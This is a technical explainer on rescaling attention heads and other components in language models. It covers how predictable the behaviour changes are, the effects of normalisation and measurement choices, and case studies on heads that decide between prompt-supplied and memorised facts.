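# Rescaling the internal components of language models: how predictable the change in behaviour is

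## What it means to rescale a component, and what counts as a predictable response

Rescaling a component of a language model means multiplying its contribution to the computation by a chosen number, the scaling factor, while the model runs. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the component, 2 doubles its contribution and −1 reverses its sign. The components are mostly attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier text to the current position. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that researchers still use to try out methods, has 144 attention heads, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024.

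The practice grew out of ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace it to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who set the heads of the BERT model to zero one at a time and found that most of them contributed little. Researchers use factors other than zero to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, note that finding the best factor often takes trial and error. If behaviour follows the factor along a steady curve, a person can choose a setting without testing each one, but if the curve jumps, turns back or differs on every prompt, each setting needs its own test.

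### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each text position. Every component adds its output to the stream, and later components read from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

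Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. The attention heads work independently, each moving information between positions and adding its own term to the sum. The MLP block (a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. When a certain pattern is present in the stream, each of its neurons adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the neuron is active.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, because the ratio of their probabilities is e raised to that difference.

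Because the stream is a sum, a single component is easy to single out. Let o be its output at some position and r everything else in the stream there. Rescaling replaces r + o by

x(s) = r + s·o,

where s is the scaling factor. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, write the same edit as h(1 + βα), with h the activation vector, α a learned number for each location in the model and β a dial that they turn from −1 to 1. Their s is therefore 1 + βα, and β = 0 restores the original model.

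Stoehr and colleagues compare rescaling with the more common method of adding a steering vector, h + βv, where v is a fixed vector that need not resemble anything the component computes. A steering vector can push the stream in any direction, but the direction is the same on every prompt. Rescaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the component's output o on the current prompt, so a moderate factor has almost no effect when o is close to zero. Rescaling also requires learning far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt and one site in each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, they count 912 scaling factors, compared with 1,459,200 steering vector entries.

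### Where the factor acts

The phrase "scaling a head" covers several different edits. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's work in three steps. The head computes a value vector for each token it can see, mixes these vectors in proportions given by its attention weights, and multiplies the mix by an output matrix before adding the result to the stream. Because every step is a multiplication, a uniform factor has the same effect (bias terms aside) whether it multiplies all the value vectors, the mix, the output matrix or the finished output. The effect of a selective factor depends on where it is applied.

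*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a head's whole output by one positive number, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. A small learned function computes this number separately for each token of the prompt. The method does not rescale the output at generated tokens, so the edit affects the answer only because later tokens attend to the altered prompt.

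*ASGuard* (2025) describes a finer edit that uses a separate factor for each channel, meaning each number in the head's output before the output matrix. As Obidov and colleagues point out, unequal factors can change the vector's direction as well as its length, so the edited head may write something into the stream that the original head never wrote. Fixed factors can also be built into the weights by multiplying the matching rows of the output matrix by them, which gives the same result as the run-time edit with no extra computation.

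Single attention weights are the narrowest target. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, wanted to scale only the links from certain words to certain others within a head. They compute the head's output twice, once normally and once with those links blocked, and use

o_scaled = o_blocked + α·(o_normal − o_blocked).

This is again the formula r + s·o, except that r now includes the unblocked remainder of the head and α multiplies only the difference between the two outputs. Because attention weights sum to 1, blocking some links raises the weights of the rest, so this difference includes a small effect from the redistribution in addition to the contribution of the blocked links.

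Another way to edit attention weights is to set a target value instead of a scaling factor. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the scores before the softmax until the total attention from one set of tokens to another equals a chosen value, such as 0.01 or 0.99. A target of 0.99 raises attention nearly twentyfold in a head that originally gave those tokens 0.05 of its attention, but by only about two thirds in a head that gave them 0.6. Converting between results stated as targets and results stated as factors therefore requires the original weights.

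The point in the code where the edit is applied also matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) starts from an error in an existing implementation, which zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's final output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads together by then, so the slice doesn't correspond to any single head. Huang compared this edit with a correct one, made before the output matrix, on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the two edits were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Rescaling at the wrong point could therefore produce an orderly response curve that doesn't describe any component of the model.

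### A straight line and an S-shaped curve

Suppose a prompt has two candidate tokens, A and B. The rest of the model gives a logit difference of −1, a mild preference for B, and one head adds 2 in favour of A. Scaling that head by s makes the logit difference −1 + 2s.

| Scaling factor s | Logit difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
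| 2 | 3 | 0.95 |

The logit difference changes linearly with s, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the two tokens are equally likely and flat at both ends. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 therefore adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds 7, even though the head is unchanged and the logit difference rises by the same amount each time.

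In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to a related technique that swaps activations between two runs, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the logit difference because components add to it. Probability is less predictable, since a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when an edit lowers the wrong answer's logit, or when it damages the model generally on a prompt where the wrong answer had been ahead, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

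The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio for how strongly the last token of a sentence's subject stands out in factual recall. The ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. With a different way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

Accuracy is even coarser, because it depends only on whether the right token ranks first. In the example, a model that always picks the likelier token switches from B to A as s passes 0.5, and its answer is otherwise constant. Averaging over many prompts makes this change more gradual, except when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Huang's model scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, where no edit could lower the score, and 99.5% on the copying task, where an edit could reduce the model's confidence without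 changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer still showed differences on both tasks.

The straight line also assumes that r stays fixed while s varies. This is true at the point of the edit, so the formula is exact there. But components in later layers take the edited stream as input and change their own outputs, so by the end of the model r also depends on s, and the formula only approximates the final output. Part of the change in later layers may offset the edit, an effect known as self-repair. Kadem and Zheng note more generally that the effect of removing one head often depends on which others are present.

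### What normalisation does to a large factor

In almost every model, one source of curvature is the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, and again before the model computes logits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives the formulas for two versions of this step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Without these factors, RMSNorm would output a vector of the same length for every input, preserving only the input's direction.

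Suppose r has length 4 and the head's output o has length 1 and is perpendicular to r. Then r + s·o has length √(16 + s²), and the head's share of the normalised vector is s/√(16 + s²). This share is 0.24 at s = 1, 0.71 at s = 4 and 0.98 at s = 20, while the share of r falls from 0.97 to 0.71 to 0.20. Scaling the head's output by 20 therefore roughly quadruples its share and greatly reduces the share from the rest of the model. Raising s from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the head's share, to 0.45, but raising it from 20 to 40 adds hardly anything because the share is already close to 1.

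*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum relation among components, in which enlarging one shrinks all the others in proportion and removing one enlarges them. Removing a head as short as the one in the example enlarges the others only slightly, raising r from 0.97 to 1.

Normalisation can even make a response rise and then fall. Suppose a later component responds equally to the directions of r and o. It receives (4 + s)/√(16 + s²), which rises from 1.00 at s = 0 to 1.21 at s = 1 and 1.41 at s = 4, then falls to 1.18 at s = 20. The head's output keeps the same direction throughout. The response falls because normalisation shrinks the contribution from r as the head's output grows. A curve of this shape therefore need not mean that the rescaled component has changed its role.

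How far real models depart from a straight line at ordinary factors has to be measured. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 small in two ways. The first removed the head (s = 0) before the final normalisation and recomputed. The second, the usual shortcut, kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value, which treats the step as linear. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the shortcut was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the error was zero. They measured a single logit, and some of the error may cancel in a difference between two, but an error of about half at s = 0 is still a reason not to assume that the response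 is linear.

### Smooth, monotonic, predictable

A response curve can be smooth, monotonic or predictable without being the other two, but descriptions of these curves tend to use the three words interchangeably. For example, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) describes the effect of scaling certain heads as "smooth, predictable" in one place and as "smooth, monotonic" in another.

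A response is smooth if a small change in the factor produces only a small change in behaviour. The logits on a fixed text are almost guaranteed to respond smoothly, because nearly all of a transformer's operations are smooth. A smooth curve of logits or probabilities is therefore weak evidence of anything special about a head. Generated text can change abruptly, because it is produced one token at a time, and a tiny shift in the logits can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

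A response is monotonic if it moves in only one direction over a stated interval. The interval matters because a response can be monotonic over one range but not over a wider one, as in the normalisation example, which is monotonic from 0 to 4 but not from 0 to 20. Floro and Benedetto applied one kind of edit to eight models with factors from 0 to 3. Some of the resulting curves rose steadily, some flattened and some turned down.

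A response is predictable, to a stated accuracy, if someone who has not yet run the edit at that factor and on those prompts can say what it will do. Anyone who has the formula can predict the curve (4 + s)/√(16 + s²) without error, even though it is not monotonic. The probability in the two-token example is smooth and monotonic, but linear extrapolation fails to predict it. The probability rises by 0.46 between s = 0 and s = 1, and another rise of that size would take it to 1.19 at s = 2, above the maximum of 1. The true value is 0.95. Linear extrapolation of the logit difference gives exactly 3, which is correct, so whether a response counts as predictable depends partly on the scale used to predict it.

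Whether a response counts as predictable also depends on what is being predicted. The direction of a change is the easiest target, and a correct prediction for one head is weak evidence because a guess would be right about half the time. Predicting the size is harder, and a forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming no change or drawing a straight line through known points. The straight line can be inaccurate even between those points. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that multiplying head outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, including on heads whose complete removal clearly mattered. For those heads, a straight line between the responses at 0 (removal) and 1 (no rescaling) would not have reliably predicted the response at 0.5.

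Huang tested whether the effects carried over to new prompts by choosing the five most influential heads on 100 copying prompts and measuring them on 100 others. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.974). This is good evidence that the effects were not an accident of the first set, but every prompt in both sets followed the same four-word template, so the result doesn't show whether the effects hold for prompts of another form.

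Side effects are the changes that the edit was not meant to cause, and they cannot be predicted from a forecast of the intended effect. Stoehr and colleagues include a test for side effects in their definition of a good intervention, which should be effective (it reverses which of two answers the model prefers), faithful (it leaves unrelated tokens alone) and minimal (it changes few places). They measure faithfulness by comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Because they compute it over the whole vocabulary, including the two answers, some of the measured divergence comes from the intended effect.

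A forecast gives a value for the response before the edit is run, at a factor or on prompts that were not used to produce that value. It may be based on other points on the curve, or on the model's gradients, which give the slope of the response at s = 1 without any edit. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads (2026)*, on steering models away from agreeing with users' mistakes, calls the results of editing attention heads more consistent and predictable than those of editing other parts. Its evidence is a grid search over many combinations of steering strength and number of heads, in which the results varied in an orderly way. This is a useful description of regularity, but it is not a forecast, because nobody had to commit to a value before seeing the results.

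### How much an edit achieves

Leverage is how much a behavioural measure changes in response to an edit, and there is more than one way to quantify it.

Leverage defined as a slope is the change in the measure per unit of the factor at a particular point, usually s = 1. The two-token example has a slope of 2 in logit difference everywhere, but its slope in probability is 0.50 at s = 0.5, 0.39 at s = 1 and 0.09 at s = 2. Leverage defined as a range is the total change over a fixed interval. From s = 0 to s = 1.5, the interval Kerce uses, the example changes by 3 in logit difference and by 0.61 in probability. A range suits someone who intends to use the whole interval, but it hides the shape of the curve, and if the curve rises and falls back within the interval, the difference between its ends can be zero. The remaining definition divides the intended effect by the side effect, such as the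 points of accuracy lost on unrelated questions. This is often the most relevant figure for steering a model, because a head that strongly changes the intended behaviour is of little use if rescaling it also badly damages other behaviour.

The choice of unit also matters when comparing models. Imagine a second model with an identical head, which also adds 2s, but in which everything else gives −5 instead of −1. Over the same interval, its logit difference also moves by 3, but its probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.12. Measured in probability, rescaling the head has more than five times as much effect in the first model as in the second, entirely because of differences outside the head. Logits are safer for this comparison, though not perfect. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that models often differ in the absolute scale of their logits, so 3 units may be a large shift in one model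 and a modest one in another.

Ratios of leverage are unreliable when the smaller figure is close to zero. Kerce compares two models on 50 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and reports that removing a pair of heads has an effect 23 times larger in one than in the other. The two effects are 1.15 and 0.05 percentage points. The smaller one has a standard deviation of 0.63 points; if that is the spread over the 50 sentences, its average has a standard error of about 0.09 points, nearly twice the average itself. The ratio would have been 8 if the smaller effect had been 0.14 points, and negative if it had been −0.04. Such data can establish that one effect is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference of 1.10 points, given with its uncertainty, conveys this better than a ratio. Leverage per unit of side effect has the same problem whenever the side effect is tiny.

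### What the two kinds of control rule out

The effect of an edit is hard to interpret without a comparison, which a control model provides. A control model differs from the studied model in one respect and receives the same edit. Kerce's control differs in its training objective. One model was trained to predict the next token from every layer and the other only from the last layer, with the same architecture, data and other settings. If the edit has a larger effect in one model, the architecture and data cannot be the reason.

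Baroni and colleagues' work on normalisation shows why an edited model should be compared with a control that has had the same amount of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small while removing its normalisation, and its loss (prediction error, lower being better) on held-out web text was 3.080, against 3.101 for the original model. A control fine-tuned for the same amount with its normalisation intact reached 3.013. So removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.067, and the apparent gain over the original came from the extra training. The comparison is still imperfect, because the model without normalisation also trained with an additional loss term. Edits to particular heads are also hard to compare across separately trained models, because head numbers don't correspond between them. "The same edit" has to mean editing the heads that do the corresponding job, which someone must first find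 in each model.

A random-head control tests whether the choice of heads mattered by applying the same edit to heads drawn at random. A control model can't show this, because any two heads in the studied model might have had the same effect. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 matched to the chosen five by layer. Removing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets. No set of either kind lowered it by as much as the chosen heads did.

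Comparisons with randomly drawn heads depend heavily on how the draws are matched to the chosen heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that removing a chosen group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B eliminated 97.1% of the model's ability to use repeated text. Removing a random set of equal size from the remaining heads eliminated 2.9%. A layer-matched random set eliminated 90.5%, but the chosen group filled so much of many layers that 222 heads were unavoidably in both sets. In GPT-Neo, random sets did 63.5% of the damage when matched for size and 97.1% when matched for layer, so there is little support for the claim that the chosen heads were special. Matching by layer or number also does not equalise the lengths of the heads' output vectors, and a head with a longer output disturbs the residual stream more, whatever it carries.

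If the chosen heads affect the measured task more than random heads do, they matter to that task, but they may matter just as much to other tasks. Huang tested for this by subtracting the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large. In a larger repetition, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056, which 27% of random sets matched. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, did show a difference well beyond that of random heads.

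## Heads that weigh the prompt against memorised facts

A prompt sometimes contradicts what the model learned in training. If a user writes "The capital of Germany is Paris" and then asks for the capital of Germany, the model can copy Paris from the prompt or recall Berlin from memory. Researchers call the copied answer the in-context or counterfactual answer, and the recalled one the memorised or factual answer. Either can be the better choice, because the user may be supplying news the model lacks or trying to mislead it. Such conflicts are convenient for studying rescaling because the experimenter knows both candidate answers in advance and can track the difference between their logits.

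### A single head in Pythia-1.4B

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt stated a false capital ("The capital of Poland is London") and then asked for the capital. They let the model write a full sentence and checked whether it contained the prompt's city or the memorised one. Pythia-1.4B, their main model, gave the prompt's city in 26% of answers, the memorised city in 43% and neither in 31%.

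To find heads worth rescaling, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the model had given the in-context city and 100 on which it had given the memorised one. For each of the model's 384 heads, they multiplied the head's output by the output matrix and then by the vectors that the model uses to compute the two cities' logits. This gives the head's direct contribution to each logit, and the difference between the two contributions shows which answer the head favours. The method, called direct logit attribution, leaves out a head's effects through later layers. Among the heads that consistently favoured one answer, they tried different scaling factors for the value vectors on the same 200 prompts and picked the head that changed the most answers.

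They chose head 7 in layer 15 (written 15.7, counting from 0) as the "memory head" and 19.14 as the "in-context head". Reversing the memory head's output worked better than removing it. The most successful edit multiplied the output by −0.7, which switched the model's answer from the memorised city to the in-context one on 86% of the tuning prompts.

On the full set of prompts, this edit raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut that of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. It worked about equally well for common and rare countries, although the unedited model had recalled the capitals of common countries more often. The other edits had much weaker effects. Amplifying the memory head raised memorised answers only to about 50%. Amplifying the in-context head raised in-context answers by 12 percentage points and cut memorised answers by about 20, and it hardly helped when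 the false capital was a city that appears often in the training data. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention heads may not be enough to restore memorised answers, because earlier work had located much of a model's factual knowledge in the MLP blocks.

Rescaling one head by a single number raised the share of answers giving the in-context city by 60 points, while memorised answers fell by 39 points. The other 21 points came from answers that had previously named neither city, most of which had just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The edit also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the in-context city. An answer that starts by repeating the prompt's first sentence is likely to go on repeating it, so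 the edit may have changed the city partly by changing how the answer began.

The phrasing of the prompt strongly affects how often a model gives the memorised answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, retested the behaviour in 31 models, without rescaling any heads. With the question format of Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt ended instead with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it did so 95% of the time. In the Pythia models, the difference between the most and least favourable of five phrasings ranged from 23 to 90 points. The effect of rescaling head 15.7 could therefore be quite different under another question format, and can't be inferred from the 60 points measured under Yu and colleagues' format.

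The best factor did not carry over from one model to another either. For the memory head, the factor listed in an appendix is −2.8 in Pythia-2.8B and −6.8 in GPT-2 XL. For head 15.7, the factor is −0.7 in the main text but −1.5 in the appendix. Five of the twelve factors in the appendix are exactly 10 or −10, so these are probably limits of the search range rather than true optima.

The edit also failed to generalise to other facts. Yu and colleagues rescaled the same heads by the same factors on CounterFact, a collection of false statements on many subjects, such as which company developed a product. Both the in-context and the memorised answers became less frequent, and invalid answers became more frequent. This may be because head 15.7 seems to supply geographical information rather than memorised facts in general. When Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights into the main directions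 that it can write into the residual stream, many of them corresponded to place names and nationalities. On another sample of prompts, the same procedure selected a different head, 11.11. Rescaling it had a similar effect, but it had no such clear interpretation. A head can therefore have a large effect on this task without being the only one that does or having a role that is easy to identify.

### Multiplying one attention weight

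In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) independently studied a wider range of facts and pushed the models the opposite way, towards the memorised answer. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete with Google or Apple. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 such prompts, drawn from CounterFact. GPT-2 small preferred the false answer on 96% of them.

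Direct logit attribution again identified a few heads. In GPT-2 small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10) accounted for about 70% of all the direct contributions in favour of the factual answer. Both attend to the word Google and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, rather than raising the logit of Apple. Removing the two heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, which confirmed that they were already slightly suppressing the copying.

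To strengthen this suppression, Ortu and colleagues multiplied only the attention weight from the last position to the false word. Let a be that weight and u the vector that the head would write for the false word at a weight of 1. The head's output is a·u plus the contributions of all the other words, and the edit changes it to

α·a·u + (contributions of the other words).

This is the formula r + s·o, where o is now only one word's contribution and s is α. Because the edit comes after the softmax, the other weights stay the same, so the total is no longer 1. With α = 5, a weight of 0.6 becomes 3, a value the head could never produce by itself.

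Ortu and colleagues tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and found that 5 gave the most factual answers in both models, so the effect must level off or reverse at higher factors. Editing two attention weights in GPT-2 small raised the factual share from 4% to 50%, and editing three in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. The effect was much larger in GPT-2 small, where the odds of a factual answer (factual to counterfactual answers) rose from about 1:24 to 1:1, compared with a rise from 3:7 to 1:1 in Pythia-6.9B.

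These gains are much larger than the 6 or 7 points that Yu and colleagues achieved in the same direction. Ortu and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including their broader range of topics, the way they framed the prompts and the narrower edit. The heads also have different functions, since head 15.7 writes place names while L10H7 and L11H10 suppress a word that the rest of the model would otherwise copy. Suppressing that word helps the factual answer only when the factual answer ranks second. Ortu and colleagues tried to ensure this by keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

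### What the reproduction found

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, checked that filter and found that it had not worked as described. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, and Pythia-6.9B completed 9,137. They built new, properly filtered sets and repeated the experiments, multiplying the original heads' attention to the false word by 5. They call this edit "ablation", although it amplifies the attention. The main findings held in both models. In GPT-2 small, the factual share rose from 4.98% to 46.15%, close to the original result.

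In the original study, Ortu and colleagues picked the heads that stood out in the attribution scores and tried four scaling factors. They gave no rule for these choices, which Dotsinski and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrarily decided". The procedure does not determine how many heads to include, or whether a head with a large direct contribution is also a good one to amplify. Dotsinski and colleagues kept the same choices so that their results would be comparable.

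For a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, they had to choose the heads themselves, and the scores were less clear about which to pick. One head, L27H20, clearly favoured the counterfactual answer, but support for the factual answer was spread over many heads. Setting L27H20 to zero raised the factual share from 15% to 22%. Multiplying the attention weights of the two strongest factual heads, L28H15 and L31H14, by 5 had about the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B, so size alone probably doesn't explain the weak response. Either more heads are involved in this model, or direct attribution misses the heads that matter, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

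The effect of the edit also depended on the subject of the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject categories, and two of these, vehicles and computers, contained more than half of the prompts. Nearly all the prompts in these two categories ask which company makes a product, and the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". With the factor of 5, factual answers outnumbered counterfactual ones only in these two categories and in "Internet and Telecom". The overall figure of about 50% is therefore an average over categories with quite different results.

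Dotsinski and colleagues also changed the opening word of the prompt, "Redefine", and in another version replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). The table gives the share of GPT-2 small's answers that were factual, counting only factual and counterfactual answers. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how much the edit multiplied the odds of a factual answer.

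| Opening of the prompt | Factual share, unedited | Factual share, factor 5 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23.0 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13.5 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 16.8 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% | 16.3 |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15.0 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14.2 |
| Redefine, then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 15.8 |

Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of the edit depends largely on the opening word. The gain does vary from 29 to 44 percentage points, but the edit multiplies the odds by a nearly constant factor, between 13 and 17 for six of the seven openings. This is roughly what one would expect if the edit shifts the logit difference by a similar amount whatever the opening. Multiplying the unedited odds for each of the other openings by 16.3, the factor for "Redefine", predicts the edited share with an average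 error of 3 points. Adding the "Redefine" gain of 41 points instead gives an average error of 6. The calculation is retrospective, and it concerns one model, one pair of heads and closely related prompts.

The shares in the table leave out answers that were neither factual nor counterfactual, and the edit made these more common. With the question format, 1,403 of 4,329 prompts received such an answer after the edit. When these answers are counted, the factual share rose from 50% to 64%, rather than to the 94% in the table. Such answers are expected from heads that work by suppression, because suppressing the copied word can let any other likely word become the answer. The question format without the edit worked about as well as the edit did on the original prompts.

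### Choosing heads that work on several kinds of prompt

The failures to transfer might come from rescaling itself or from how researchers chose the heads. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They used prompts with no false statement, one false sentence or a false paragraph, and kept only heads whose rescaling helped on all three types. That requirement excludes many heads, because the same head can favour memory after a false sentence and the prompt after a false paragraph.

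Their method runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of the chosen heads, and the second adds a multiple of each saved output to the corresponding head. The multiples range from −3 to 5, depending on the head. Saving the outputs first prevents edits in early layers from altering the vectors added in later layers.

Li and colleagues chose the heads using four examples about capital cities and tested them on six kinds of facts, including which sport an athlete plays and who wrote a book. In Gemma-2B, average accuracy rose from 11.3% to 75.3% after a false sentence and from 0.2% to 73.4% after a false paragraph. Accuracy without a false statement barely changed, from 78.1% to 79.1%, so the edit did little damage to ordinary recall. A version that rescaled the heads in a single run reached 59.4% and 52.7% after a false sentence and a false paragraph, respectively. In Llama 3 8B,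 a close relative of the model that responded weakly in the reproduction, the two-run method raised accuracy from 11.0% to 84.2% after a false sentence. Heads chosen on capitals therefore also worked for unrelated facts. The results are weaker evidence that a particular scaling factor would carry over, because Li and colleagues tuned the factors on validation data.

Some heads also keep their role across datasets in models that take images as input. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tests LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 on pictures that contradict memorised facts. Strengthening the 20 heads that most favoured the factual answer made both models rely more on those facts. Of the 20 heads that most favoured the counterfactual answer on a second set of pictures, 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 were also in the top 20 on the first set.

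### Learning the factors

All these methods choose the heads first and then search for a factor. Stoehr and colleagues instead put a factor on every location in the model, usually the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at each token position, and used gradient-based training to learn which factors should differ from 1. In their formula h(1 + βα), training sets every α, and a person adjusts β afterwards. They trained on prompts about false capitals, like those of Yu and colleagues, and on sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", where the right continuation is Anne.

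Training pursues the three goals of effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality together. For effectiveness, let d(β) be the logit of the correct token minus that of the wrong token when the dial is at β. The edit should make the correct token win at β = 1 and the wrong token win at β = −1, each by at least a margin m. The penalty for one prompt is

max(0, m − d(1)) + max(0, m + d(−1)),

and the effectiveness score is minus the average penalty, so 0 is the best possible value. Suppose that m is 0 and the correct token leads by 2 at β = 1 but still leads by 0.5 at β = −1. The first term is then 0, the second is 0.5 and the prompt contributes −0.5 to the average.

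The faithfulness score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the two dial settings. The minimality score is minus the sum of the absolute values of all the α's, a penalty that drives most of them towards zero and so leaves most locations unscaled. Training maximises

effectiveness + λ_F · faithfulness + λ_M · minimality,

where the weights λ_F and λ_M set how much effectiveness to give up for the other two goals.

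If the response to β were a straight line, d(β) = d₀ + kβ, the edit would satisfy the effectiveness goal (with m = 0) only if the slope k were at least |d₀|, which is large enough to cancel the model's initial preference for either token. The training goal sets no condition on the response for β between −1 and 1. In an example from GPT-2 XL, Stoehr and colleagues vary β across this range and show the two tokens' logits crossing. The logits must cross at least once if they change continuously and the edit succeeds at both ends, but the training goal does not guarantee that they cross only once or that halving β halves the effect.

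The learned factors are consistent with earlier work on which heads matter. At the last token position of Pythia-1.4B, training gave large factors to many of the heads that direct attribution had identified, including the memory head of Yu and colleagues (layer 16, head 8 in Stoehr and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 1). In GPT-2 small, training singled out L10H7, one of the two heads that Ortu and colleagues had amplified. It also picked some heads in lower layers, which direct attribution tends to miss.

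Attribution methods that agree on the location can still give scores that fail as scaling factors. Stoehr and colleagues inserted the scores from three methods directly in place of α. The scores from activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs, and from a faster approximation of it worked on both the original prompt and another with a different country. Those from direct logit attribution failed on both prompts. They were on a much larger scale than the learned factors, and the method does not relate a head's score to the factor that would reverse the answer.

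### Learned scalars and learned steering vectors

For comparison, Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors with the same goals and at the same locations, using h + βv instead of h(1 + βα). In GPT-2 XL, the vectors have 1,600 times as many parameters as the scalars. The researchers tried both methods on GPT-2 small with many combinations of λ_F, λ_M and m, and compared the results on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other result beats on one goal without doing worse on another. Each method produced about half of the frontier for effectiveness and faithfulness, but scalars produced about 85% of the frontier for effectiveness and minimality.

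The 85% is partly a result of how they measure minimality in this comparison, which is by counting the parameters whose absolute value is at least 0.01. In GPT-2 small, each activation vector has 768 entries, so a scalar edit at one location uses one parameter, while a vector edit uses up to 768. Counting edited locations would have been fairer, since it would have shown whether scalars achieve the same effect by intervening in fewer places.

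Stoehr and colleagues conclude from the frontiers that scalars are as effective and as faithful as steering vectors, but their test of generalisation is less favourable to scalars. They trained each kind of edit on prompts about false capitals and measured its effectiveness on those prompts, on new prompts with the same wording and on prompts with different wording. The third row of the table is for a version whose factor depends on the activation.

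| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Learned steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Activation-dependent scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

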